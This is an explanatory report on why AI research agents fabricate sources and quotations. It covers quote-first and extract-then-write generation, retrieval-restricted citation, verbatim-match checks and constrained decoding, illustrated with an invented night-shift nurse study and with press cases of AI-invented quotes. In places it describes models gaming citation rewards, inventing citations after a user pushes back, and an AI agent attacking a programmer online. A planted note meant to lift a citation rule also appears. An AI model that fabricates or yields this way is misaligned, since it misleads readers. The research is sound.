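# Quote-first and extract-then-write generation as tests of why AI research agents fabricate

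## What are these methods, and how can they show why models fabricate?

An AI research agent is a system built around a large language model that takes a question, searches for sources, reads them and writes a report with citations. These reports sometimes contain fabrications, which are sources, quotations or findings presented as taken from evidence when nothing the model read contains them. The familiar example is an invented journal article, but citing a real article for a result that appears nowhere in what the model read is also fabrication.

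Developers have tried to prevent fabrication by changing the order of work. In quote-first generation, the model copies out exact passages before writing an answer based on them. This is a type of extract-then-write generation, in which one step selects the evidence, as quotations or pointers to passages, and a later step writes the text from it. Other systems restrict what the model may cite, or check the draft after it is written. These methods are meant to make reports more reliable, but they also work as experiments. Each one blocks a way for false statements to enter a report, so which errors disappear and which remain is evidence about where errors come from.

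### How a research agent makes a report

Commercial and academic agents increasingly share one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing, according to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026). *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a typical design. An orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, assigns research tasks. Reader agents extract information from the documents a search returns, and an aggregator combines their extracts into a "mini-report" on each task. The orchestrator then either assigns new tasks or calls a writer agent to write the final report. Every piece of evidence carries an identifier computed from its web address, so a citation can lead back to the page.

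Little of the original page may reach the writing stage. Long searches gather a lot of text, which agents compress; the agent in *QUEST* (2026), for instance, keeps compact summaries of what it has found so far. Some designers use instructions to keep these notes faithful to the sources. The extraction prompt in *DAGent* (2026) forbids prior knowledge and requires a document identifier, a web address or an exact passage behind every factual claim. Such instructions don't guarantee accurate notes, however. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare the sequence of hand-offs to a game of telephone, in which both facts and citation markers can degrade along the way. Some systems also handle citation separately. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a lead agent with separate sub-agents for searching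 and for citing. When one agent writes and another cites, the citation doesn't necessarily show where the sentence came from.

### The three interventions

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) is a clear example of choosing evidence before writing. The model first selects evidence spans, which are continuous stretches of source text. It then groups the spans into ordered clusters, one for each planned sentence. Finally, it writes each sentence from its cluster and the sentences already written, and the cluster becomes that sentence's citation. In the prompted version, ordinary code searches the source documents for each span and discards any it cannot find. The version with specially trained models uses constrained decoding, which gives zero probability to any token (a word or piece of a word) that would stop the span from being an exact copy of source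 text.

Another restriction limits the model to citing retrieved passages. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called ALCE, in which the system splits its sources into 100-word passages, shows the model several numbered passages, and has it cite them by number, as in [3]. The model never has to write an author or a title, so it has no occasion to invent one, and code can reject a number that matches no passage. The model can still attach [3] to a sentence that passage 3 does not support.

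Separate verification keeps the writing process the same and adds a verification pass, which compares finished claims with their sources. Code can check quotations by verbatim match, which tests whether a quotation appears in the source, ignoring harmless formatting differences. Checking whether a passage supports a paraphrase requires comparing meaning, so most systems use a judge model, a second language model that reads the claim alongside the evidence.

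### Six candidate causes

Take an invented source, a page about an observational study, containing this sentence:

> Among 4,200 nurses we followed for six years, those on regular night shifts were 18% more likely to report high blood pressure than those on day shifts.

The researchers recorded which nurses worked nights rather than assigning them to shifts, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. An agent reads the page as source [1]. Each cause below could lead it to give a different false account of the evidence. These sentences and the study by Harlan and Osei are also invented.

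| Cause | Sentence in the report |
|---|---|
| Recall from training | Nurses on night shifts were 40% more likely to report high blood pressure [1]. |
| Copying error | Nurses "on regular night shifts were 18% more likely to develop high blood pressure" [1]. |
| Evidence lost between steps | Nurses on night shifts had blood pressure 18% higher than nurses on day shifts [1]. |
| Citing after the fact | Night work raises blood pressure by disrupting sleep [1]. |
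| Overstatement in rewriting | Night shifts cause high blood pressure [1]. |
| Pressure to look sourced | Harlan and Osei (2021) found the same pattern in hospital porters. |

With recall from training, the model replaces what the page states with something stored in its weights, so the 40% comes from some better-known study. If this is the main cause, making the model copy out its evidence first should remove many errors, and the errors should cluster on famous subjects. Passage identifiers should help little, since [1] is a real passage whatever number precedes it. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested the influence of familiarity by replacing the real people, places, dates and quantities in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones, while keeping the arithmetic and chronology intact. Nine models answered the same questions about both versions. On reasoning questions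 whose answers changed with the names, all nine did worse with the invented version, by as much as 15.7% on one type of question. Familiarity clearly matters, but when the models failed on an invented document they rarely gave the real-world answer, which is evidence against the simple explanation that a remembered fact overwrites the one on the page. *The Library Theorem* (2026) reports a case that fits this explanation better. A model that looked up entries through an index was right every time on numerical content, but its accuracy on encyclopedia content fell to 27% at a store size of 200, because it answered from memory before the lookup had finished.

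In a copying error, the model has the passage in its context but reproduces it wrongly, here writing "develop" instead of "report". Checking for a verbatim match should catch every such error, constrained decoding should make them impossible, and passage identifiers remove the need to copy. A quote-first rule without a check on the quotes should make copying errors more common, because the model has more to copy.

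Evidence can be lost between steps only in a system with at least two steps. Suppose a reader agent's note on the nurses was "nights vs days: high blood pressure +18%", and the writer, which never saw the page, mistook a difference in the likelihood of high blood pressure for a difference in blood pressure level. Giving the writer excerpts instead of notes should prevent this error, but asking it to quote its evidence first should not, if the evidence it quotes is the note. A verification pass would also have to check the sentence against the page to find the error, because the sentence looks consistent with the note.

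A model that cites after the fact writes the sentence first and then looks for a passage that seems to fit. This cause of fabrication is hard to observe because the resulting citation can be correct. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has learned from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that agrees. The output is the same as if the model had used the document. To test for the difference, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) took four consecutive words from a model's answer, appended them to a passage the model had not cited for that claim, and ran the question again. On one set of Wikipedia questions, the model cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims, although the original passage was still available. This shows that shared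 wording can influence which passage a model cites. Concluding that the model's answer was fixed before it used any passage requires a further inference.

If citing after writing causes many of the errors, choosing the evidence first should remove those errors, and passage identifiers alone should not. ALCE deliberately included citing after writing as a baseline. The model answered from memory, and a retrieval program then attached the closest passage to each sentence. On one question set, the 2023 version of ChatGPT scored nearly as high for correctness this way as when it wrote with passages in view (38.3 against 40.4), but citations fully supported only 26.7% of the sentences, against 73.6%.

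An overstated claim is stronger, broader, more certain or more exact than its evidence. A model can choose the right passage, quote it exactly and cite it by a valid number, and still write "cause" in its rewrite where the study found an association. Only a verification pass that compares strength of wording should remove this kind of error. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) isolates the problem by pairing two claims with one cited passage, one worded as the passage allows and the other overstated along a single dimension. Its annotators disregard whether the overstated claim is true. For example, night shifts may well cause high blood pressure, but a passage that reports only an association doesn't support that claim.

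The last candidate is pressure to look sourced, which comes from what training or the prompt rewards. If answers with citations score better and nobody checks the citations, a model may learn to supply one whether or not it has a source. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, contrasts this with the view that models fabricate because they cannot produce the real reference. On that view, fabrication should depend only on how hard the reference is to produce. If the pressure matters, asking for citations should raise fabrication even when the model's weights have not changed, and permission to answer "no source found" should lower it. Limiting citation to retrieved passages would prevent the invented Harlan and Osei reference but leave the pressure in place, so the model might instead cite a real but irrelevant passage as [1].

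Closer reading of finished reports can't show why a model wrote any of these sentences. The table lists "Night shifts cause high blood pressure" as an overstatement, but a model could write the same words because the claim appeared many times in its training data, or because it was working from a note that had dropped the comparison. The alternative is to intervene by removing a supposed cause. If the errors continue unchanged, the removed factor probably did not cause them. This test follows the principle behind what Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* (2001) calls manipulability theories, which regard causes as handles for manipulating their effects.

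### Measuring support

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined the measures that most later work uses in some form. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are fully supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to. A source fully supports a claim if it establishes every point in the claim, and partially supports it if it establishes only some. Both measures are needed because, as Liu and colleagues observe, an answer that cited every page on the internet for every sentence would have high recall and very low precision.

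Suppose a report makes four claims that need sources. Claim A cites [1], which fully supports it. Claim B cites [2] and [3], each of which supports half of it. Claim C cites [4], which supports only part of it, and claim D cites nothing. Only A and B are fully supported, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50%. Citation [1] counts toward precision, as do [2] and [3], because B needs both for full support. Citation [4] does not count because C is not fully supported, so precision is 3/4, or 75%.

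Small changes in definition make a large difference to these figures. If partial support is enough, the same report has a recall of 75%. If only claims with citations are counted, D drops out and recall is 2/3, or 67%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* that the citation recall reported for AutoSurvey, a system that writes literature surveys, also covers only sentences with citations. Two percentages with the same name are therefore comparable only if they have the same denominator, standard of support and judge. Liu and colleagues used human annotators as judges, while Gao and colleagues used a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another.

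### When a fall in errors identifies a cause

If a quote-first rule halves the number of unsupported claims, the model may now be writing from the page instead of from memory, but the rule may also have made its answers shorter. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) starts from the observation that longer answers have lower factual precision and considers three possible reasons: early errors lead to later ones, the model has more text to keep consistent, or it uses up the facts it knows well and moves on to those it knows badly. Whichever is right, shortening an answer can look like a cure for fabrication. Naboulsi addressed this with a condition that asked for a longer answer without asking for citations. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a study of clinical questions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead compared models on claims of similar length and found that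 length explained some, but not all, of the gap between them.

Refusals distort the comparison in a similar way. For example, a model might answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong. If a new rule makes it decline the 30 hardest, including 15 it had got wrong, its error rate on the questions it still answers falls to about 7%, with no change in how it handles evidence. In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, models declined between 15% and 52% of questions, even though they all had the same prompt and the same five passages.

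The effect of extra computation is easier to overlook. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic citation score. Citation recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%, and human raters also found the citations better, although the order of reading and writing had not changed. A method that selects spans, plans and then writes sentence by sentence makes many calls to the model, so it should be compared with a plain method allowed the same amount of computation. Coverage also needs to be checked, because a system can earn nearly perfect citation scores by copying the first two sentences of the top passage and citing that passage. ALCE can detect this only because it scores the correctness of the answer separately.

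A model's prior knowledge can hide an effect as well as imitate one. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 36.65% of the test questions correctly without retrieval. The experimenters chose a different model to write the answers, because the benefit of better evidence would be hard to see in a model that already knew so many of them. Another precaution is to hold the evidence fixed. In the clinical study, Zhang and colleagues ran retrieval once and gave every model the same sections, so that differences in searching could not be mistaken for differences in writing.

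An experiment also needs a control run in which nothing is changed. In one variant of their test, Khan and Bhuyan planted the four words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited the doctored passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. With no words planted, it had cited that passage every time, so the high rate came from how they had selected the passage.

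Even a well-controlled gain may not identify a single cause. Hirsch and colleagues separately tested two changes to one research agent. They replaced its intermediate notes with raw excerpts, which addresses evidence lost between steps, or told the orchestrator not to use information without citations, which addresses the use of uncited material. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the excerpts and to 69.6% with the instruction, while the score for overall report quality hardly changed in either case. The standard errors are around four points, so even the size of the gain is uncertain. Finding out which problem the agent had would require sorting the errors by type and seeing which types became rarer. This is especially important for quote-first generation because it does two things at once. It makes the model return to the source text, which should weaken recall from training,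 and it fixes the evidence before the model writes the sentence, which should prevent citing after the fact.

### Unsupported by the quotation, or by anything the model read

Suppose the agent writes that, among 4,200 nurses followed for six years, those on regular night shifts were 18% more likely to report high blood pressure than those on day shifts. Beside the claim it quotes only the second half of the source sentence, from "those on regular night shifts" onward. A judge that sees only the claim and the quotation must rule the claim partially supported, because the quotation omits the number of nurses and the six years. Yet the page supports the whole claim, so the agent chose its quotation badly but fabricated nothing. The difference between poor quotation and fabrication matters in practice, because in the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, most of the evidence missing from the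 quotations was in sections the models had read.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, use two checks to separate misattribution from fabrication. They first compare each cited claim in a report with the documents it cites. If those do not support the claim, they search everything the agent retrieved. If they find support there, the claim has the wrong citation and they call it a misattribution. Otherwise, they count it as a fabrication. An experiment that uses only the first check cannot distinguish the two, so an intervention may appear to prevent fabrication when it has only improved the choice of quotation.

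When there are several agents, "anything the model read" also depends on which agent one means. The writer in the nurse example had read a note but not the page. Hirsch and colleagues therefore judge each agent against its own inputs, so a writer that faithfully repeats an invented figure from a note is not counted as having invented it. The figure is still a fabrication, and the place to look for its cause is the agent that wrote the note.

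## How do language models get quotations wrong?

Quotations are useful for studying why models fabricate because they are easy to check. The quoted words either appear in the source or they don't, whereas careful readers can disagree about whether a paraphrase is fair. The kind of error can also suggest its cause. If nothing in the source resembles the quotation, the model probably wasn't working from the source, but if only one word is wrong, the model probably had the text in its context or had seen it in training.

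### Five kinds of false quotation

Some false quotations have no original. *The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum's 2026 book about the effects of AI on truth, quotes the technology journalist Kara Swisher as comparing a language model to a mirror. Swisher told The New York Times that she "never said that" (*Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*). Rosenbaum also attributed two quotations to *How Emotions Are Made*, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. Barrett said that neither is in the book and that both get the science wrong. The quotations sound like a popular book about emotion, but not like Barrett, who tends to avoid the word "truth".

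Language models can present a paraphrase of a real source as a direct quotation. *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* recounts that in April 2026 the newspaper quoted Poilievre, leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". The newspaper later replaced the remark and explained in a correction, which Willison (2026) reproduces, that the words were a summary of Poilievre's views that "A.I. rendered as a quotation".

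People can also excuse an invented quotation by calling it a paraphrase. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor, published AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 posts on his newsletter. He said he had worked from AI summaries and should have presented the words as paraphrases. One of the people he misquoted replies in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) that there was nothing to paraphrase, because the eight experts he quoted from a special issue on journalism did not appear in it. Readers can therefore check whether a quotation was really a paraphrase by looking for the original passage.

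Silent changes are smaller errors, in which the writer, human or machine, alters a word or punctuation mark without saying so. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) compared an AI system's quotations from interviews with those in a published study of the same interviews, and found that the human researchers had shortened one quotation, added a comma and removed an ellipsis. Those changes did no harm, but altering one word can change the meaning. In *The Brain That Goes Quiet*, Jo (2026) asked a small model to repeat a technical answer, and the model changed "VRAM slack" to "RAM slack". The new sentence was therefore about the computer's main memory (RAM) instead of the memory on its graphics card (VRAM).

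In a splice, words from two places appear as one continuous passage. Suppose the invented page about night-shift nurses also contains this sentence:

> Our data do not show that night work causes high blood pressure.

An agent could join the start of the page's other sentence to the end of this one and produce "Among 4,200 nurses we followed for six years, night work causes high blood pressure." The researchers wrote all of those words, but they deny the claim. A quotation in Rosenbaum's book adds false words to real ones. The philosopher Lee McIntyre wrote of "a form of ideological supremacy", but he didn't write the next phrase, about displacing truth "as a societal value". McIntyre thought the addition would have been acceptable without quotation marks.

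Finally, a real quotation can be attributed to the wrong source. Rosenbaum's book credits a quotation to Meredith Broussard's *Artificial Unintelligence*, but Broussard said it in a 2023 radio interview. A model can make the same mistake within a single transcript by presenting the interviewer's words as the participant's.

### How false quotations reached print

The New York Times found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the parts of Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* that it reviewed. Rosenbaum at first acknowledged "a handful", but by October the count was 26, according to his *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026). He had used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine his language. Five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes caught the obvious fabrications, such as dead links and false document numbers, but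 missed the quotations that read smoothly.

Rosenbaum puts part of the blame on the editing, in which AI "fixed" some quotations. A model asked to polish a chapter is likely to change quotations without notice, since nothing in the request exempts the words inside quotation marks. This could explain the ending added to McIntyre's quotation. It is a poor explanation for the quotations attributed to Swisher and Barrett, because neither recognizes an original that could have been edited.

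The technology site Ars Technica retracted an article in February 2026 for a similar reason. The article quoted a blog post by Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, about an AI agent that had attacked him online. One of the quotations was "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* showed that no such sentence appears in the post.

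There are two accounts of how Ars Technica came to publish fabricated quotations from Shambaugh. Shambaugh had set up his blog to block AI agents, and in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* he guesses that the reporters asked a chatbot for quotations and that it made some up when it could not open the page. Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible, gave a different account in his statement in *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*. He said he had tried to extract exact passages with an experimental tool built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The tool refused because the post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with a paraphrase that he took for Shambaugh's own words. He also admitted that he had not checked the quotations in his notes against the blog, according to Slashdot's *Ars Technica's AI Reporter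 Apologizes For Mistakenly Publishing Fake AI-Generated Quotes*. Ars Technica dismissed him, according to Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

The two accounts imply different causes. If Shambaugh is right, the model had nothing to copy. If Edwards is right, the model had the whole post, and the error arose because a paraphrase entered his notes without being marked as one, much as a research agent's evidence can degrade between steps. Edwards's account seems more reliable because he was there and Shambaugh was guessing, although Edwards was working with a fever and very little sleep.

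Edwards's case is the better evidence of the two, but it doesn't count against quote-first generation, because the extraction tool never ran and he did not ask ChatGPT for quotations.

### Why generating a quotation differs from copying a file

A language model produces a quotation the same way it produces any other text, one token at a time. It has no operation for copying stored characters directly, as a computer does when it copies a file. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and the system picks one. Having the source passage in the context window, which is the text the model can read while it answers, makes the correct next token much more probable, but not certain.

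Small chances of error add up over a long quotation. If each token has an independent probability *p* of being right, a quotation of *n* tokens is exact with probability *pⁿ*. A 50-token quotation is exact 95% of the time when *p* is 99.9%, but only 61% of the time when *p* is 99%.

Real errors aren't independent, though. They are most likely where the true wording is less common than an alternative. In the nurse sentence, the model could follow "18% more likely to" with "develop", which is common in medical writing, instead of "report". It then continues from the wrong word. Always picking the most probable token doesn't solve the problem, because that token is sometimes wrong.

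*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) shows this with a famous passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Given the preceding text, the model's most likely continuation, at 14.8%, was one edit away from the original. The exact text came second, at 14.3%. The other five of the seven most likely continuations were within three edits of the original. The six near misses had a combined probability of about 38%, so the model was more than twice as likely to produce one of them as to quote the passage correctly.

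### Quoting from training and quoting from the page

The Gatsby passage came from the model's training, and few texts are so well known. For most sources, a model quoting from training has only a partial trace of the wording to go on. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, tried to strengthen this kind of quoting with a method called Quote-Tuning. They sampled several answers to each question from a model and scored each answer by its overlap with Wikipedia:

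> overlap = 25-character sequences in the answer that occur in Wikipedia ÷ all 25-character sequences in the answer

They then paired a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length and, without any human labels, trained the model to make the first more probable relative to the second.

For Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023, the overlap rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions like those used in training, and the answers stayed about the same length. Telling the model to use information attributable to Wikipedia raised the overlap only to 36.2%. Generating 32 answers and keeping the one with the most overlap reached 50.4% but took much more computation. The tuned model also improved on a different set of questions, from 26.8% to 41.4%, and the method raised the overlap of Llama 3.1 8B from 33.0% to 43.0%.

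These figures are not rates of correct quotation. Twenty-five characters is only about four or five words, so stock phrases count as matches, which helps explain why the untrained model already scored 34.9%. An answer spliced together from several articles can also score well, as can a quotation with a silent change. If one character in the middle of a 125-character quotation is wrong, 25 of its 101 sequences fail to match, and it still scores about 75%. Quote-Tuning showed that training can make a model reuse more of the wording it has seen, but a research agent must quote pages that it has just retrieved and may never have seen in training.

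Newer measurements of that task come from interview research, where researchers give a model the transcripts and have it pull out quotations. In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, all 21 sampled quotations were in the transcripts. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) had a worse result with one of its two set-ups: 68 excerpts, or 27%, were summaries instead of direct quotations, and two more contained only the interviewer's speech. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) reports a strict hallucination rate of 1.2%, or 12.4% when partial matches and facilitators' speech that the model had coded wrongly are included.

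The studies used different systems and definitions, so their rates are not comparable. In the last study, about nine-tenths of the errors were not strict hallucinations. Putting the source in the context window seems to make outright invention uncommon, but it still leaves many paraphrases, partial matches and quotations attributed to the wrong speaker.

Models do occasionally quote sentences that are not in the text they were given. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a cited page supported a passage of legal writing. In one example, GPT-5 justified approving a citation by quoting a sentence that it claimed the case "explicitly says". The page it was given was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City and did not contain the sentence. GPT-5 may have reproduced words from elsewhere in the case or made them up.

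The format of the text may also affect how well a model copies it. Jo gave a model with about one billion parameters the same answer in several formats and told it to repeat the answer. It succeeded in all nine attempts when the answer was a bare line after a marker, and in none of nine when the answer was a quoted string or a field in JSON, a common data format. Nine attempts at one text with one very small model can't show that this holds generally, but if it did, it would be a problem for quote-first systems, many of which pass evidence around in JSON. Repetition within the text also mattered. The model copied a 232-token answer perfectly but failed on a repetitive one of 236 tokens, drifting into paraphrase and Chinese.

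### How a verbatim match works

Ordinary code can find most of these errors by searching the source for the quotation. The simplest method is an exact match, in which every character must agree, but this rejects some accurate quotations. For example, a web page may use curly quotation marks where the model writes straight ones, or text from a PDF may break a word across two lines.

The usual remedy is a normalized match. Before searching, the code converts both texts to a common form by replacing curly quotation marks with straight ones, reducing runs of spaces to one and rejoining words split at the end of a line. Normalizing too much can hide errors, because code that strips out all punctuation would accept "1.8%" as a match for "18%".

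An elided match handles quotations that contain an ellipsis. The code splits the quotation at the ellipsis and looks for the pieces in the source, in the same order. Models do shorten quotations this way. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* describes one example, which the paper's author judged relevant and not fabricated.

| Check | Should pass | Should reject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | "18% more likely to report high blood pressure" | "18% more likely to develop high blood pressure" |
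| Normalized | The same words, where the page splits "pressure" across two lines | "1.8% more likely to report high blood pressure" |
| Elided | "Among 4,200 nurses ... those on regular night shifts were 18% more likely to report high blood pressure" | "Our data ... show that night work causes high blood pressure" |

The last quotation in the table is dangerous because a basic elided match accepts it even though the ellipsis omits "do not". Both of its pieces occur in the source, in order and in the same sentence. Code can reject any gap that contains "not", "no" or "never", but omitting "rarely", "if" or "failed to" can also change a sentence's meaning. It is safer to forbid ellipses and make the model give two separate quotations, or to show the omitted words to whoever checks the claim. Limiting gaps to a single paragraph also prevents the model from using an ellipsis to join distant passages.

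Some systems accept an approximate match instead, which is even riskier. The sentence "Our data do not show that night work causes high blood pressure." has 64 characters. Deleting "not" and a space removes four of them, so the altered sentence is about 94% similar to the original and passes a 90% threshold.

A judge model is a poor substitute for a text search. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, some of the difficult citations that GPT-5 wrongly accepted came from passages with a supposedly verbatim quotation. In 92% of those cases, the quoted words were absent from the cited page, so a text search would have flagged nearly all of them. The 92% figure doesn't measure how often GPT-5 made these mistakes. The two checks work better in sequence, as in the clinical study *Verifiable by Construction*, where the judge model saw only quotations that had passed a verbatim check.

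### What a match removes and what it cannot see

Code that discards every quotation without an exact match in the named source will remove any that are invented, paraphrased, altered by even a word, or spliced without a mark. A careful normalized match does nearly as well. No instruction to the model can give as strong a guarantee. Because the check removes these errors whatever their cause, an experimenter can learn little about the causes from the final report and has to record the discarded quotations. A system can also avoid copying errors altogether by having the model point to a passage and having code insert the words.

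Whether matching a quotation catches a false attribution depends on which text is searched. A search of *Artificial Unintelligence* would not find Broussard's words, but a search of everything an agent had retrieved would find them if that included the radio interview, and the false attribution would be missed. When two people speak in the same document, searching the right document doesn't show who said the words unless the code also tracks the speakers.

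A quotation can match its source word for word and still mislead. The nurse page contains the words "do not show that night work causes high blood pressure". A quotation that starts after "that" reads "Night work causes high blood pressure", and it passes a check that ignores capitals. Quoting the full sentence would fix this example, but not one in which the qualification comes a sentence later. A check should also set a minimum length for quotations, because one as short as "high blood pressure" will match almost any page on the subject.

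A match between a quotation and its source also doesn't show that the source is accurate. In the neurorehabilitation study, software had transcribed and translated the discussions before the model read them, so a quotation could match the transcript without being what the participant said. An agent that retrieved the Ars Technica article before its retraction could have copied Shambaugh's supposed words exactly, cited the article correctly and passed every check described here.

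## What changes when a model may cite only passages it has retrieved?

A model that writes its own references can cite sources that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of cited web addresses are fabricated, and distinguishes whether a cited source exists from whether it supports the claim. Limiting a model to passages it has retrieved should remove invented sources, but it won't necessarily make the cited sources support the claims better.

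Developers can restrict a model to citing retrieved passages more or less strictly. The weakest method is to instruct the model to cite only the numbered passages in the prompt. Code can enforce the rule by rejecting citations to any other number after the model finishes the draft, or by blocking those numbers while the model writes. In the strictest form, the model only points to a stretch of source text, and software copies that text into the draft.

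### Telling the model to cite only what it has

In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) tested an instruction on a task that made it hard to follow. They gave a model four real papers and asked for a roughly 600-word review of related work on six subtopics. The prompt required at least one citation per subtopic, but none of the four papers covered the last two, so the model could not meet the requirement honestly.

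Two OpenAI models, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.2, wrote 90 drafts across three such tasks. For half of the drafts, the prompt let the model draw on any literature it knew, while for the other half it restricted the model to the four papers and required a placeholder describing the missing evidence for any unsupported subtopic. Code looked up every cited identifier in the catalogue of the arXiv paper repository. A citation counted as fabricated if its identifier did not exist or belonged to a paper with a different author or year.

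| Model | Literature allowed | Fabricated citations | Unsupported subtopics marked with a placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | Any | 0 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
| gpt-4o-mini | Four papers | 0 of 108 | 58 of 60 |
| gpt-5.2 | Any | 34 of 135 | 0 of 30 |
| gpt-5.2 | Four papers | 0 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

When the models could cite anything, gpt-4o-mini ignored the instruction to cite and wrote confidently about the unsupported subtopics. The more capable gpt-5.2 did provide citations, but it fabricated a quarter of them and cited 41 real papers from memory. When the models could cite only retrieved passages, neither fabricated a citation, and they left placeholders in 88 of the 90 gaps.

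Only seven of the 34 fabricated citations had identifiers that don't exist, while the other 27 had real identifiers with the wrong author or year. For example, gpt-5.2 cited "Kwiatkowska et al., 2011" with an identifier that belongs to an unrelated bioinformatics paper. Code that tests only whether an identifier exists would have passed all 27. It is safer to compare identifiers with the list of supplied papers and to have software fill in the author and year.

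The experiment does not isolate the effect of the restriction, because the restricted prompt also included a ban on fabrication, the placeholder and a warning that a draft with any outside citation would fail its approval check. The placeholder may account for much of the reduction in fabrication, since it gave the model an acceptable way to leave a gap. The scoring also did not test whether the four real papers supported the sentences that cited them, so a draft with no fabricated citations could still have contained unsupported claims.

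Jha and colleagues also ran preliminary tests of the same approach on invented data. In one, the prompt asked for a results section that included findings absent from the data, such as a p-value or a running time. gpt-4o-mini made up a number for all 60 missing findings without the rules and for 16 of the 60 with them. gpt-5.2 did so for 22 of 30 without the rules and for none with them. In another test, the models were asked to make a cautious paragraph "more polished and compelling". They added unsupported numbers or superlatives, or removed cautious wording, in all 45 revisions without the rules and in 28 of 45 with them. The rules were less effective against changes to claims than against invented citations.

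A model can also stop following an instruction when a user objects to it. After a model left placeholders, Jha and colleagues sent a second message saying that the editor would not accept them and wanted real citations. The smaller model then supplied an invented or outside citation for 26 of 36 unsupported subtopics, while gpt-5.2 did so for two of 24. Both models ignored a fake editorial note, planted among the papers, lifting the restriction. Code that compares citations with the list would apply the same rule whatever the user said.

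### Rejecting or blocking unknown identifiers

If an agent has retrieved passages numbered 4, 12 and 17 but its draft cites [15], code can find the error by checking the list, but the developer must decide what happens next. Deleting the citation leaves a claim with no source, which lowers citation recall. Deleting the whole sentence reduces coverage. Sending the draft back lets the model look for the right passage, but it may replace [15] with another number from the list without doing so.

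Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing [15] in the first place. The system arranges the valid identifiers in a prefix tree, where identifiers that start with the same tokens share a branch. At each step, it finds the tokens that continue toward a valid identifier and masks the rest, which means setting their probability to zero. It then rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens so that they add up to one:

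> new probability of an allowed token = its original probability ÷ total original probability of all allowed tokens

The table shows an example with invented probabilities, in which each digit and bracket is one token. The model has just opened a bracket and favors the nonexistent [15].

| Written so far | Model's original probabilities | Masked | Probabilities after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening bracket | 1: 60%; 3: 20%; 4: 20% | 3, and everything else except 1 and 4 | 1: 75%; 4: 25% |
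| Opening bracket, 1 | 5: 70%; 7: 20%; 2: 10% | 5, and everything else except 2 and 7 | 7: 67%; 2: 33% |
| Opening bracket, 1, 7 | Closing bracket: 90%; 0: 10% | 0, and everything else except the closing bracket | Closing bracket: 100% |

If the model had generated 4 at the first step, it could only have closed the bracket next. Here it generated 1, and the mask then removed 5, to which the model had given a high probability. The most likely result is [17], a real passage that the model originally gave a much lower probability than the nonexistent [15]. The mask may therefore have replaced an invented source with an irrelevant one, and the finished report would not show this. To measure how often this happens, an experimenter must record the probabilities of the tokens that the mask removes.

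In da Silva, Yan and colleagues' *GRAFT* (2026), a model searches a collection of 11,359 scientific papers by generating identifiers under a prefix tree. The tree guarantees that the identifiers are valid but not that they are relevant, so the system also consults a graph of related papers and gives no credit to results that the graph does not link to the query. This raised the share of correct papers found in the top 20 results by about 13% relative to combining the results without the graph. This gain is somewhat inflated because the same graph determined which papers counted as correct.

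### Exact quotations in GopherCite

DeepMind's GopherCite (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*) applied masking to quotations as well as to the names of sources. It is a version of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, trained to answer questions using pages from Google Search. Each answer consists of a claim, the title of a page and a quotation from that page, separated by special markers. In one example, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the page is "Scooby-Doo", and the quotation is a sentence that lists the cartoon's characters.

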